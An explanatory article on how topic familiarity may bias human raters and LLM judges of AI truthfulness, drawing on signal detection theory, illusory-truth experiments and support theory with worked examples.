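# Familiarity and topic biases in human and model graders of AI truthfulness

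## What a truthfulness grader is and what counts as bias

A truthfulness grader is a person or language model that judges whether an AI system's claims are true. Developers combine many of these judgments into a score, usually the share of a system's answers that the graders accepted, and use it to compare systems or train better ones. Suppose graders accept claims about the French Revolution more readily than claims about the tax records of medieval Burgundy, regardless of whether the claims are true. A system that mostly answers questions about the Revolution will then look more truthful than an equally reliable system that mostly answers questions about Burgundy.

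In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. They preferred truthfulness as a standard because a grader can check statements against the world without settling what an AI system believes or whether it has beliefs at all. An honesty standard also leaves a loophole, because training that rewards both honesty and a false statement may produce a system that believes the falsehood. They suggested that developers could use truthfulness grades to train systems, certifying bodies could use them to test systems before release, and adjudicators could use them to rule on complaints afterwards. A grader can do harm either by condemning a well-founded statement or by endorsing a false one.

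At least part of the grading has to be automatic, because people cannot do it all by hand. Evans and colleagues point out that if a system states a serious falsehood on one input in a thousand, an evaluator needs thousands of inputs just to estimate the rate. They also wanted evaluators to understand every important topic at least as well as the system under evaluation. If an evaluator with less knowledge penalises claims it cannot check, users lose accurate information that only the system could have provided. If it lets those claims pass, the system can lie without penalty. Graders face a smaller version of this choice whenever a claim falls outside what they know, and they may not make it the same way on every topic.

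### Who does the grading

Human raters often work from a reference answer, which is a correct answer written beforehand. The guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024) told raters to act like a teacher marking an exam and to accept an answer if it meant the same as one of the references. For example, "December" was wrong if the reference was "December 20". Raters who felt they lacked the knowledge to decide could mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" for later review. Without that option, raters have to label an answer true or false even when they don't know which it is.

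A model grader, often called an LLM judge, is a language model with a prompt that describes the grading task and the form the verdict should take. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared model graders with and without a reference answer in the prompt. Without one, the graders agreed closely with human experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) reports experiments in three languages, and its title indicates that the graders erred towards crediting wrong answers.

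*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses balanced accuracy to measure how much a reference answer helps a grader. This measure averages the grader's success on correct answers with its success on wrong ones, so guessing scores 0.5. On one set of 500 pairs, a model grader scored 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither. The reference helped partly because correct answers in that test simply repeat it. The benefit also depends on there being only one acceptable answer. When many different outputs were acceptable, a single reference led the grader to fault correct sentences.

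A reference answer also doesn't stop a model grader from using what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers in four sets of questions with wrong ones and asked thirteen model graders to mark answers against them. On science questions, with a substitute drawn at random from answers of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The worst failures were rejections of answers that matched the substituted reference. Accuracy also fell further when the substitute was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. The test is artificial, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, and most references in ordinary use are right. Still, familiarity made graders stricter in this test, so it can't be assumed always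 to make them more generous.

Familiarity can influence graders most when they have no reference, because they must rely on memory, on how plausible the claim sounds, or on whatever they have time to look up.

### Three kinds of familiarity

"Familiar" can mean three things, which an experiment has to keep separate. *Topic familiarity* is how much a grader has encountered the subject of a claim. *Claim familiarity* is whether the grader has encountered that particular claim before. *Familiar wording* is text of a kind that the grader finds easy to process, whatever it asserts. For language models, researchers can measure familiar wording with perplexity, a number for how poorly the model predicts a text. Familiar wording has low perplexity.

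A person can be familiar with a topic but not with a particular claim about it. Nearly everyone knows the Eiffel Tower, for example, but hardly anyone has seen a figure for its weight. Someone who hears the same figure three times in a week becomes familiar with the claim without gaining better evidence for it. The figure can also be stated in a smooth encyclopaedic sentence or a clumsy translation, and the claim stays the same.

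Outside the laboratory the three tend to occur together, because widely discussed subjects produce claims that people often repeat in well-worn phrases. This makes it easy to attribute an effect to the wrong one. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) mentions an example. Researchers first found that model graders favour their own text, and later work linked this preference to how familiar the text was, as well as to which family of models had written it.

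Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily instances come to mind. In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When asked whether the list held more men or more women, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, asked to recall the names, produced on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Tversky and Kahneman did not think the habit foolish, because common things usually are easier to recall, but it can mislead when something else, such as fame, also aids recall. Familiarity might sway a grader's verdict in a similar way, though the experiments dealt with frequency, so applying them to the truth of single claims takes a further step. A grader who knows a subject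 well may quickly think of facts that fit a false claim about it, or of the fact that refutes it.

### Why more "true" verdicts do not prove bias

Graders can call more of a system's claims true on familiar topics than on unfamiliar ones without being biased. The system may simply be right more often on familiar topics, perhaps because its training text covered them better. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false claims on every topic. If the system is right 80% of the time on familiar topics and 50% of the time on unfamiliar ones, this grader will call 68% of the system's claims true on familiar topics and 50% on unfamiliar ones.

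To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator needs to know which claims are true and count the grader's verdicts on true and false claims separately. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of true claims that the grader calls true. The *false acceptance rate*, F, is the share of false claims that the grader calls true. If p is the share of all claims that are true, the grader calls a share pH + (1 − p)F of all claims true. This reported score therefore depends on the grader's H and F as well as the AI system's p.

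Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, turns H and F into two more useful numbers. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard version for a memory test, and it carries over directly. Each claim gives the grader some amount of evidence that it is true. The amounts follow a bell curve with a spread of 1, centred on d′/2 for true claims and on −d′/2 for false ones. The grader says "true" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold c. It follows that

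H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. Write z for the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The distance d′ ("d-prime") measures *discrimination*, how well the grader separates true claims from false ones. The criterion c measures *leniency*, how readily the grader says "true" regardless of the facts. A negative c means the grader is lenient, and a positive c means it is strict. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses signal detection theory to break language models' performance on factual questions into parts, without claiming that the models work this way internally. Applying the theory to graders likewise doesn't imply that they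 work this way internally.

### A worked example

Let a grader judge claims on familiar and unfamiliar topics, with half the claims true in each set.

| | Familiar topics | Unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False acceptance rate, F | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Share reported true | 65% | 45% |
| Accuracy of the grader | 75% | 75% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| Criterion, c | −0.51 | +0.16 |

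For the familiar topics, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.40) = −0.25, so d′ = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and c = −(1.28 − 0.25)/2 = −0.51. For the unfamiliar topics, z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.20) = −0.84, so d′ = 1.37 and c = +0.16. The d′ and c values are calculated from unrounded z-values.

This grader's accuracy is 75% in both columns, so checking accuracy alone would reveal no problem. But the errors are of different kinds. Out of 100 familiar claims, the grader accepts 20 false ones and rejects 5 true ones. Out of 100 unfamiliar claims, it accepts 10 false ones and rejects 15 true ones. These errors make the AI system appear 20 points more truthful on familiar topics than on unfamiliar ones, although it is not actually more truthful on them.

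With 100 true and 100 false claims in each set, the difference in d′ is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The difference in c is more than four times its standard error. A test of that size would detect the shift in leniency but provide almost no evidence about whether the grader also discriminates slightly better on familiar topics.

The gap stays at 20 points for any share of true claims, provided the share is equal in both sets, because H and F both differ by 20 points between the columns. If 90% of the claims were true, the grader would report 85% as true in the left-hand column and 65% in the right-hand column. The 85% is below the actual share, even though the grader is lenient in that column, because it rejects more true claims than it accepts false ones. The word "leniency" needs care because some researchers use it differently. *Three Ways Classical Test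 Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), for instance, defines it as the grader's total minus the correct total. By that measure, the grader in the left-hand column is lenient by 15 points when half the claims are true and strict by 5 points when 90% are, although its behaviour and its criterion c of −0.51 are the same in both cases.

Real graders can also be strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model grader with human raters on answers to legal questions. The two agreed on 88.3% of answers, but the human raters accepted 72% and the model grader only 62.1%. If we take the human verdicts as the truth, the published counts give a hit rate of 85% and a false acceptance rate of about 3%, so d′ is 2.89 and c is +0.41. The model tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified. If this kind of strictness varied by topic, it would distort comparisons just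 as leniency does. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that scores become biased in this way when a grader performs unevenly across a test set.

### What familiarity might do to a grader

One hypothesis is that familiarity makes graders more lenient. On familiar topics, c would fall while d′ stayed roughly the same, so the grader would accept more true claims and more false ones, as in the table. This differs from a general truth bias, which is an excess of "true" verdicts across all topics, whether familiar or not. Researchers have also measured that bias in models.

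A rival hypothesis is that familiarity acts as expertise and improves discrimination. People and models that know a subject should be better at catching errors in it, so H rises and F falls. A grader might go from H = 0.7 and F = 0.3 on unfamiliar topics to H = 0.9 and F = 0.1 on familiar ones. If half the claims were true, it would mark 50% of claims true in both cases, but its accuracy would rise from 70% to 90%. The scores for unfamiliar topics would still be less trustworthy, but weaker discrimination alone would not tilt them towards "false". Both effects could also occur together, so an experiment has to report H and F separately, not just their sum.

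The effect of familiarity may also depend on how the question is asked, so the same grader could look biased under one procedure but not another. A grader who must call each claim true or false needs a threshold for saying "true", and familiarity can shift it. In a paired comparison, the grader says which of two claims is more likely to be true. A general readiness to say "true" then cancels out if both claims concern the same topic, but if only one topic is familiar, familiarity may still influence the choice.

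The cleanest test would have people and models grade the same AI answers, varying topic familiarity while holding the share of true claims constant. No published experiment appears to do all of this, so the evidence has to come from studies that each do part of it.

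## How people rate new claims about familiar topics

Begg, Armour and Kerr (1985), in *On believing what we remember*, came close to testing whether people judge claims more leniently on topics they know. In their first two experiments, people rated new details about familiar topics as truer than new details about unfamiliar topics. Because all the details were new, earlier exposure to the claims cannot explain the difference. Familiarity with the topic seems to have made the claims more believable.

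This doesn't yet show that human raters of AI answers are more lenient on well-known subjects, because recognising more of the true details would also raise their average rating. A higher rating also doesn't always mean that someone accepts a claim, since they may only have moved from "probably false" to "unsure".

Most later studies have repeated whole claims instead of presenting new claims about a familiar topic. They provide better measurements and two competing explanations, which make different predictions about Begg and colleagues' result.

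### The illusory truth effect

People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported it in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977). Their subjects rated 60 plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other fields on three occasions, two weeks apart. Few students were likely to know whether the statements were true. For example, one correctly said that lithium is the lightest metal, and another falsely said that the capybara is the largest marsupial. Ratings rose for the statements repeated at every session, while ratings of the statements that appeared only once did not change from session to session.

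The rise was similar for true and false statements. In the signal detection model, adding the same amount of evidence to every claim has the same effect on verdicts as lowering the threshold c by that amount. It is therefore impossible to tell from verdicts alone whether repeated claims feel truer or people need less evidence to accept them, but either way the grader is more lenient towards claims it has seen before.

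The effect is moderate. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite a meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) that put it at d = 0.53 for word-for-word repetition. This means repeated claims were rated, on average, about half a standard deviation higher than new ones. The two encounters with a claim can be minutes, weeks or months apart.

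Hassan and Barber tested how truth ratings change after many repetitions. In their first experiment, 51 people read trivia statements between one and nine times and rated how interesting they were. A week later they rated the truth of those statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The old statements averaged 4.49 and the new ones 3.76. A second experiment showed statements up to 27 times. Truth ratings kept rising with repetition, but by less and less, and the largest increase came from seeing a statement for the second time. All the statements were true, so these experiments don't show how many false claims people would have accepted after 27 showings.

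### Two explanations and what they predict

The most common explanation is *processing fluency*, the ease with which a person takes something in. A repeated claim is easier to process, and people treat ease as a sign of truth because they have learned that the two often go together. People also rate statements as truer when they are easy to process for other reasons, such as a readable font or clear speech, which supports this explanation. *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims* (McLennan, 2023) mentions an experiment in which people rated the proverb "woes unite foes" as truer than "woes unite enemies", which means the same but doesn't rhyme.

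Unkelbach and Rom (2017) proposed a different account, the *referential theory*, in which a claim feels true if the things it refers to are already coherently linked in memory. Most people link "student" with "teacher" but not "sailor" with "secretary." Repeating a claim strengthens the links between its parts. Hassan and Barber treat the two accounts as compatible because these links should also make the claim easy to process.

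The accounts make different predictions about a new claim on a familiar topic. Suppose someone reads that the Nile flows northwards and later has to judge whether the Nile is the longest river in Asia. If anything that makes a claim easier to process also makes it feel truer, the familiar words "the Nile" should lead people to judge the second claim true more often than a wholly new claim, but less often than a repeated one. On the referential theory, people should judge the second claim true no more often than a wholly new one, because reading the first sentence did not link the Nile with Asia.

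### McLennan's test

McLennan ran three experiments to decide between these predictions. He wrote 280 trivia claims, half of them true, and dropped any that fewer than 15% or more than 85% of people in a preliminary study had called true. He then chose 160 of the remaining claims that people were likely to be unsure about. Across participants, each claim appeared equally often as a repeated, part-familiar or new claim, so a difference between the conditions can't be due to one having more true claims.

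In the first experiment, 292 people read 40 claims and rated how interesting they were. They then spent ten minutes on picture puzzles before judging 40 claims true or false. Ten of these were exact repeats, ten were new, and twenty were part-familiar. Ten of the part-familiar claims reused the subject of an earlier claim, as in the Nile example, and the other ten reused the verb and object.

People called repeated claims true 25 percentage points more often than new ones. They called claims that were only partly familiar true slightly less often than new ones, but this difference was statistically significant only when the familiar part was the verb and object, where it was 5 points.

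McLennan repeated the experiment with 208 people and a delay of about 65 hours, because after only ten minutes people might have remembered the original sentence, noticed that the new one was different, and rejected it for that reason. The advantage of repeated claims fell to 15 points, and the part-familiar claims still did not differ reliably from new ones. A third experiment, with another 208 people, tested whether ease affects ratings only by comparison with the other claims people see. Some people saw part-familiar claims mixed with repeated claims, and others saw them mixed with new claims. If comparison mattered, the part-familiar claims should have seemed easier beside new claims than beside repeated ones. The mix made no difference. Repeated claims had a 13-point advantage over new ones, and part-familiar claims came within about one point of new claims in both groups.

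| Experiment | People | Delay before judging | Repeated claims compared with new ones | Part-familiar claims compared with new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292 | 10 minutes | +25 points | No gain, slightly lower in one version |
| 2 | 208 | About 65 hours | +15 points | No reliable difference |
| 3 | 208 | About 2 to 3 days for most | +13 points | Within about 1 point |

A grader who can't tell true from false on some subject and accepts half of all new claims has a criterion c of 0. If that grader's acceptance rate rose by 25 percentage points, c would fall to −0.67. A rise of 15 points would lower it to −0.39.

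### Do the two sets of experiments agree?

On their face they don't. Begg and colleagues found that a familiar topic helped a new claim, and McLennan found that it didn't.

The results may differ partly because people answered in different ways. Begg and colleagues had people rate how true each claim was, which can reveal small changes, while McLennan asked only whether it was true or false. But McLennan had chosen claims that divided opinion, so even a modest change in how true they seemed should have changed some answers. His method also easily detected the effect of repeating a claim in full. The difference in method can therefore explain the disagreement only if the effect of topic is small.

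A small topic effect is possible. McLennan calculated that he needed 400 people to have a good chance of detecting a 4-point difference, but he had 292 in one experiment and 208 in each of the others. In the third experiment, the 95% confidence intervals for the gap between part-familiar and new claims extended about 7 points in one direction and 5 or 6 in the other. Those results are consistent with a topic effect of 4 or 5 points, but not with one as large as the effect of repeating a whole claim. In a comparison of AI systems, a gap of 4 or 5 points could easily determine which system ranked higher.

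McLennan also changed topic familiarity very little. Participants had read one extra sentence about the Nile, a river most of them had presumably known since childhood. His "new" claims were new to the experiment, but many could have been about subjects people knew well. Rotating the claims through the conditions made the comparison fair, but it also cancelled out the effect of what people already knew. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a recent mention of a topic, not the difference between a long-familiar topic and an unknown one.

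Hassan and Barber's results suggest why this could matter. If the first few encounters produce most of the increase in perceived truth, one more mention of a well-known river should add almost nothing, while the difference between a known and an unknown river could still be large. This is an extrapolation, because they repeated whole claims, not topics. Still, McLennan's result is only weak evidence against an effect of long acquaintance with a subject. It is much better evidence that mentioning a topic shortly beforehand does little to make the next claim about it believable.

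### Whether knowledge protects people

Human raters who have long been familiar with a subject usually know facts about it, and for a long time researchers assumed that those facts override any feeling of familiarity. Most early experiments used claims of uncertain truth, as Arkes, Hackett and Boehm (1989) noted in *The generality of the relation between familiarity and judged validity*. In their meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues concluded that familiarity affects judgments of truth only when people are uncertain, because people who know the answer rely on what they know.

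Fazio and colleagues (2015) tested this with claims that contradict common knowledge, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth. Repetition made these claims seem truer too. *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) describes the two models that Fazio and colleagues compared. In one, people consult their knowledge first and rely on how easily they process the claim only when they don't know the answer. In the other, people rely on ease of processing first and turn to their knowledge only when that ease is absent or they discount it.

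The difference is easier to see with some algebra. Let k be the probability that a person knows the answer, f the probability that ease leads them to say "true" when it gets the chance, and g the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The probability of accepting a false claim is then

knowledge first: (1 − k)[f + (1 − f)g]

ease first: f + (1 − f)(1 − k)g

With f = 0.2 and g = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the models give these rates of accepting false claims:

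| | No relevant knowledge (k = 0) | Good knowledge (k = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim not repeated (f = 0) | 50% | 10% |
| Repeated, knowledge first | 60% | 12% |
| Repeated, ease first | 60% | 28% |

If knowledge comes before ease, repetition has almost no effect on a well-informed person. If ease comes first, repetition nearly triples the false claims this person accepts, but raises acceptance of true claims only from 90% to 92%. In signal detection terms, c falls from 0 to −0.41, which means the person becomes more lenient, and d′ falls from 2.56 to 1.99, so the person also appears to discriminate less well between true and false claims.

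In both of Fazio and colleagues' experiments, the model in which ease comes first fitted the data and the other did not. This suggests that expertise may not protect raters from the effects of familiarity. However, Fazio and colleagues established what was common knowledge by testing a separate group, so some of those who judged the Atlantic claim may not have known which ocean is the largest. The experiments also tested familiarity with the false claim itself, which a knowledgeable rater may never have seen before.

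### Absurd claims

Repeating some claims does not seem to make them more believable. Pennycook and colleagues (2018) found that people believed fake news headlines more if they had seen them before, but found no such effect for the statement that the Earth is a perfect square. Fazio and colleagues (2019) then asked people to judge statements of every degree of plausibility as true or false. Repetition had a detectable effect only on statements of middling plausibility.

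They argued that repetition might nevertheless add the same amount of belief to every claim. In the threshold model, a shift of 0.39 on the evidence scale raises acceptance of a claim from 50% to 65%, but the same shift raises acceptance from 2% to only about 5%. An experiment could easily miss the smaller increase, even though repetition had affected both claims equally.

Lacassagne and colleagues used a finer measure to look for the missing effect of repetition. They took 16 of the least plausible statements, including one that elephants run faster than cheetahs, and showed each of 232 people eight of them, five times each. The participants then rated all 16 on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). New statements averaged −43.57 and repeated ones −41.21. The difference is reliable (d = 0.278), but on average people still rated the repeated statements plainly false,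 so as graders they would have rejected them.

About half the participants rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones, 19% showed no difference, and 28% rated the repeated statements as less true. Lacassagne and colleagues take this as a sign that people differ in how prone they are to the repetition effect. They may well be right, but this split is weak evidence. Each person rated only eight statements of each type, so chance alone would lead some people to rate the repeated ones lower. Testing whether those people's average difference is below zero also shows little, because they were selected for having negative differences.

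Familiarity is most likely to distort truthfulness scores for claims of middling plausibility. Raters will reject the claim that the Earth is square however often they see it. They are much closer to accepting a wrong date or a wrong cause in an otherwise sensible answer, so a small increase in familiarity can lead them to rate the error as true.

### From recent exposure to long acquaintance

When several AI systems make the same mistake on a question, a rater who marks all of their answers sees the same false claim several times within an hour, much like a participant in a repetition experiment. Given the illusory truth effect, we would expect the rater to be more lenient towards the later answers, especially since the largest increase in perceived truth comes at the second encounter. Shuffling the answers would spread this advantage among the systems, but the average score would still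 be too high.

Topics differ in how much raters know about them as well as in how familiar they feel. A rater's knowledge of the French Revolution, for example, has built up over years and includes both facts and a feeling of familiarity. The experiments described so far either created familiarity or were designed to cancel out what people already knew. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) instead used familiarity that people already had, and they measured leniency directly with the criterion c.

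In one study, students saw the names of celebrities, some fairly familiar and some not. Half of the celebrities were alive, and the living and the dead were matched for how well known they were. One group judged the claim "This famous person is alive" for each name and another judged "This famous person is dead", with about three seconds to answer. In the first experiment, with 92 students, participants accepted "alive" more readily than "dead" for familiar names but not for unfamiliar ones. A follow-up with 48 students and new names found a similar leaning towards "alive", but it was not confined to familiar names.

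In the first of these results, familiarity helped one claim more than its opposite, although each was true half the time, so the effect doesn't look like general leniency towards familiar topics. A likely reason is that thinking of a famous person brings up images of that person acting, speaking or playing, which fit "alive" better than "dead". This is roughly what one would expect of long-standing knowledge under the referential theory. A new claim seems truer if it fits the facts and images a person already associates with the subject, and less true if it clashes with them. On this view, a rater who knows the Revolution well would be too generous towards false claims that sound typical of it, and might be too harsh on true ones that don't.

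The experiments mainly tested the effect of adding a photograph that showed the celebrity at work but gave no clue to whether he or she was still alive. The photograph made people more likely to accept the claim, whether it was "alive" or "dead". c fell reliably for unfamiliar names but not for familiar ones, though the difference between the two kinds of name was significant only in the follow-up. Short verbal descriptions, with details such as hair colour and occupation, worked as well as photographs. When Newman and colleagues tested trivia statements, a photograph had a clear effect on difficult statements but not on easy ones, though the difference between the two was not significant.

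These results suggest that irrelevant detail may mislead graders more on unfamiliar topics. Someone who knows little about a subject has few facts to test a claim against, and any related detail makes the claim easier to imagine. An AI answer about medieval Burgundy that is full of names and places might gain more credibility from them than a similar answer about the Revolution, even if none of them helps show whether the answer is right. So familiar topics may not always get more generous ratings, since the effect may depend on how much detail the answer supplies.

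People can also doubt a claim because it contradicts something they remember. McLennan describes an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom in which people read a statement and then immediately judged a version with one word changed so that it contradicted the first. They rated the contradictory version as less true than new statements. Familiarity with the topic made people stricter here, which was right if the first statement was true.

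That protection may fade with time. In a study by Silva and colleagues (2017), which McLennan also describes, people read statements such as "most accidents at work happen on Mondays" and later rated contradictory versions, such as one that named Fridays instead. People tested immediately again rated the contradictory versions as less true than new statements, but those tested a week later rated them as more true. Presumably they had forgotten the detail, such as the day, but the topic still seemed familiar. McLennan found no such reversal for part-familiar claims after almost three days, but those claims didn't contradict what people had read.

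If the same is true of topics learned long ago, the most lenient raters may be people who once knew a subject and have since forgotten the details. Someone who half remembers a history course can be misled by a feeling of familiarity because they can't recall the fact that would refute a false claim. An expert can recall that fact, and a complete novice has no feeling of familiarity. Studies that compare only experts with novices would miss these half-informed raters, and questionnaires that measure only self-reported familiarity would not identify them.

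## Support theory and choosing between familiar and unfamiliar claims

Most of the people in the experiments so far judged one claim at a time. Familiarity can have a different effect in paired comparisons, where graders choose between two claims. Someone who knows a subject well can usually think of more reasons both to believe and to doubt a claim about it. Whether this helps the claim depends on how much weight the grader gives to each set of reasons.

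Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a rule for how people turn such reasons into a probability. *Support* is the strength of the evidence that a person brings to mind for a described possibility. If s(A) is the support for a claim A and s(not-A) is the support for its negation, the person judges the probability of A to be

P(A, not-A) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(not-A)]

A rater who can think of evidence of strength 6 for a claim and strength 2 against it will put its probability at 6/8, or 75%. These numbers measure how strong the evidence seems to the rater, which may have little to do with how good the evidence is. Evidence that comes to mind easily will probably count for more, as the famous names did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

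### One event, two descriptions

In standard probability theory, an event has the same probability no matter how people describe it. In support theory, support belongs to the description, so people can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Tversky and Koehler showed this by *unpacking*, or replacing a general description with a list of its parts. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) describes an experiment in which they asked students to estimate the percentage of deaths due to natural causes. The average estimate was 56%. When they instead asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average estimates were 18%, 20% and 29%, for a total of 67%. Presumably the words "natural causes" bring fewer heart attacks and cancers to mind than the list does.

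Even physicians show this effect. In surveys that Benjamin describes, they gave possible diagnoses a higher total probability when the list was more detailed. But unpacking a category can lower its judged probability if the examples are atypical. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that people estimated the probability of death from "any disease" at 55%, but from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" at 40%. They argued that the atypical examples drew attention away from the typical ones.

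A grader can therefore find one AI answer more likely than another that makes almost the same claim. "The army lost because its supplies failed" means about the same as "the army lost because food, fodder or other supplies ran out", but the second version may bring more supporting evidence to mind.

### Why knowing more need not favour a claim

Support theory alone predicts no bias towards familiar topics, because it makes judged probability depend only on the ratio of support between the two sides. Fox and Levav (2000), in *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment*, give the example of a financial analyst who knows many equally good arguments for and against a rise in American unemployment, but only a vague argument or two on either side about Djibouti. Suppose the American arguments have a strength of 8 on each side and the Djiboutian ones a strength of 2. The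 analyst's probability of a rise is then 8/16 for the United States and 2/4 for Djibouti, or 50% for both.

The formula also makes the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%. Fox and Levav report that people have come reasonably close to this in numerous experiments. They also cite exceptions, including Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), who found pairs that added up to less than 100%. If that happened mainly on unfamiliar topics, a grader would be too strict on those topics, because both a claim and its negation would seem improbable.

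Under support theory, familiarity can bias a grader only if it adds more support to one side than to the other. Newman and colleagues' celebrity experiment may be an example, because images of a famous person fit "alive" better than "dead". Fox and Levav suggested another possibility, that people comparing two claims may give less weight to the evidence against each one. This explanation requires a change to the theory.

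### A model of the familiarity bias

Fox and Levav suggest that someone deciding whether rain is more likely tomorrow in Phoenix or in Seattle may compare how easily rainy days in each city come to mind, without thinking about dry days. But estimating the probability of rain in Seattle requires considering both rainy and dry days.

In their model, people give each claim the score

α·log s(A) − β·log s(not-A)

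and choose the claim with the higher score. The weight α applies to the evidence for the claim and β to the evidence against it. If both weights are 1, the scores rank claims in the same order as the probabilities in support theory. Fox and Levav proposed that β is smaller than α when people decide which of two claims is more likely.

The table shows the results for α = 1 and β = 0.5, using base-2 logarithms, so log 8 = 3 and log 2 = 1.

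| | Familiar claim, balanced evidence | Familiar claim, more evidence against | Unfamiliar claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the claim | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Support against the claim | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Probability in support theory | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Score of the claim | 1.5 | 1.21 | 0.5 |
| Score of its negation | 1.5 | 2.08 | 0.5 |

The first column writes its probability as 0.4 + 0.1 to show what the extra evidence against costs the claim in the second column.

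With balanced evidence, the familiar claim scores 1.5 and the unfamiliar one 0.5, although both have a probability of 50%. Their negations get the same scores, so someone who reasons this way will call the familiar claim both more likely to be true and more likely to be false than the unfamiliar one. In the second column, the familiar claim still scores higher, although its probability is 40% and the unfamiliar claim's is 50%. With support of 8 in its favour, it would keep scoring higher until the support against it reached 32, when its probability would be only 20%.

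Rewriting the score separates the two things that affect it:

(α + β)/2 × log[s(A)/s(not-A)] + (α − β)/2 × log[s(A) × s(not-A)]

The first term depends on the balance of evidence, which is all that matters in support theory. The second depends on the total evidence the person has on both sides, so it gives familiar topics a bonus. With the weights in the table, the terms are multiplied by 0.75 and 0.25. The bonus disappears if α equals β and cancels out when both claims have the same amount of evidence by this measure.

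### What people chose

Fox and Levav tested these predictions in eight questionnaire studies with 1,464 participants. In the first, 135 business students at Duke University answered questions about upcoming matches against the University of North Carolina (UNC). Duke students follow men's basketball closely, but most know very little about fencing. One group said whether Duke was more likely to beat UNC at basketball or at fencing, and 75% chose basketball. The other group said in which sport UNC was more likely to beat Duke. If a Duke win is more likely in basketball, a UNC win must be more likely in fencing, so about 75% of this group should have chosen fencing, but only 56% did.

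Another study, which varied the evidence directly, asked 144 business students to imagine that someone had stolen a laptop from their office and that there were two suspects. Three facts made employee A look guilty and three made him look innocent. For example, he had access to a master key, but a colleague claimed to have been at a restaurant with him. The six facts about employee B pointed neither way. When asked who was more likely to be innocent, 41% of students chose A. When asked who was more likely to be guilty, only 21% chose B. The two shares should have been equal, because if A is more likely to be innocent, B is more likely to be guilty. The strong evidence on both sides increased the share of students who chose A in answer to each question.

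The study of college basketball compared choices with probabilities. On the eve of a tournament, 305 Duke undergraduates considered a game between Georgia Tech and UNC, two of Duke's rivals, and a game between Washington State and Washington, which play in a distant conference. Among students asked which event was more likely, 59% chose Georgia Tech beating UNC over Washington State beating Washington. Among students asked for the probability of each event, only 24% gave Georgia Tech the higher one, with ties split evenly. The model predicts this reversal for a familiar underdog, like the claim in the second column of the table. But different students answered the two questions, so the study shows a reversal between groups, not that any one student held both views.

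Averaging how often people choose the familiar option across the two versions of each question gives a simple measure of the bias. If their choices were coherent, this average would be 50%, whatever they believed about the events.

| Study | Chose the familiar event | Chose the familiar event's opposite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke sports | 75% | 44% | 59.5% |
| Corporate theft (employee A) | 41% | 79% | 60% |
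| College basketball | 59% | 74% | 66.5% |

In the four other studies that allow this calculation, the averages ranged from 55.5% to 70%. The highest figure comes from a study of American and British elections with 21 or 22 people in each group, so one person could change a result by almost 5 points. A study of the Academy Awards had groups of 25 to 31. Fox and Levav also used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Under the usual two-sided test, three of the seven studies would individually fall just short of significance. But all seven results are in the same direction, which would be unlikely if there were no effect.

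It is less certain that familiarity caused the effect. Fox and Levav acknowledge that no single survey controlled for other differences, such as how important the events were to participants. Duke students presumably care more about basketball than fencing, and people may find it easier to imagine an outcome they care about. Importance can't easily explain the laptop study's result, since both suspects faced the same accusation, but that study varied the facts participants read rather than how well they knew a subject.

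### Consequences for grading

None of the participants graded AI answers, and most of the questions concerned future events. If people weigh evidence about factual claims in the same way, a grader who compares an answer about the French Revolution with an equally well-supported answer about medieval Burgundy will tend to call the first more likely to be true. A developer who used such choices to find the subjects on which a system is most reliable would overrate its reliability on familiar ones.

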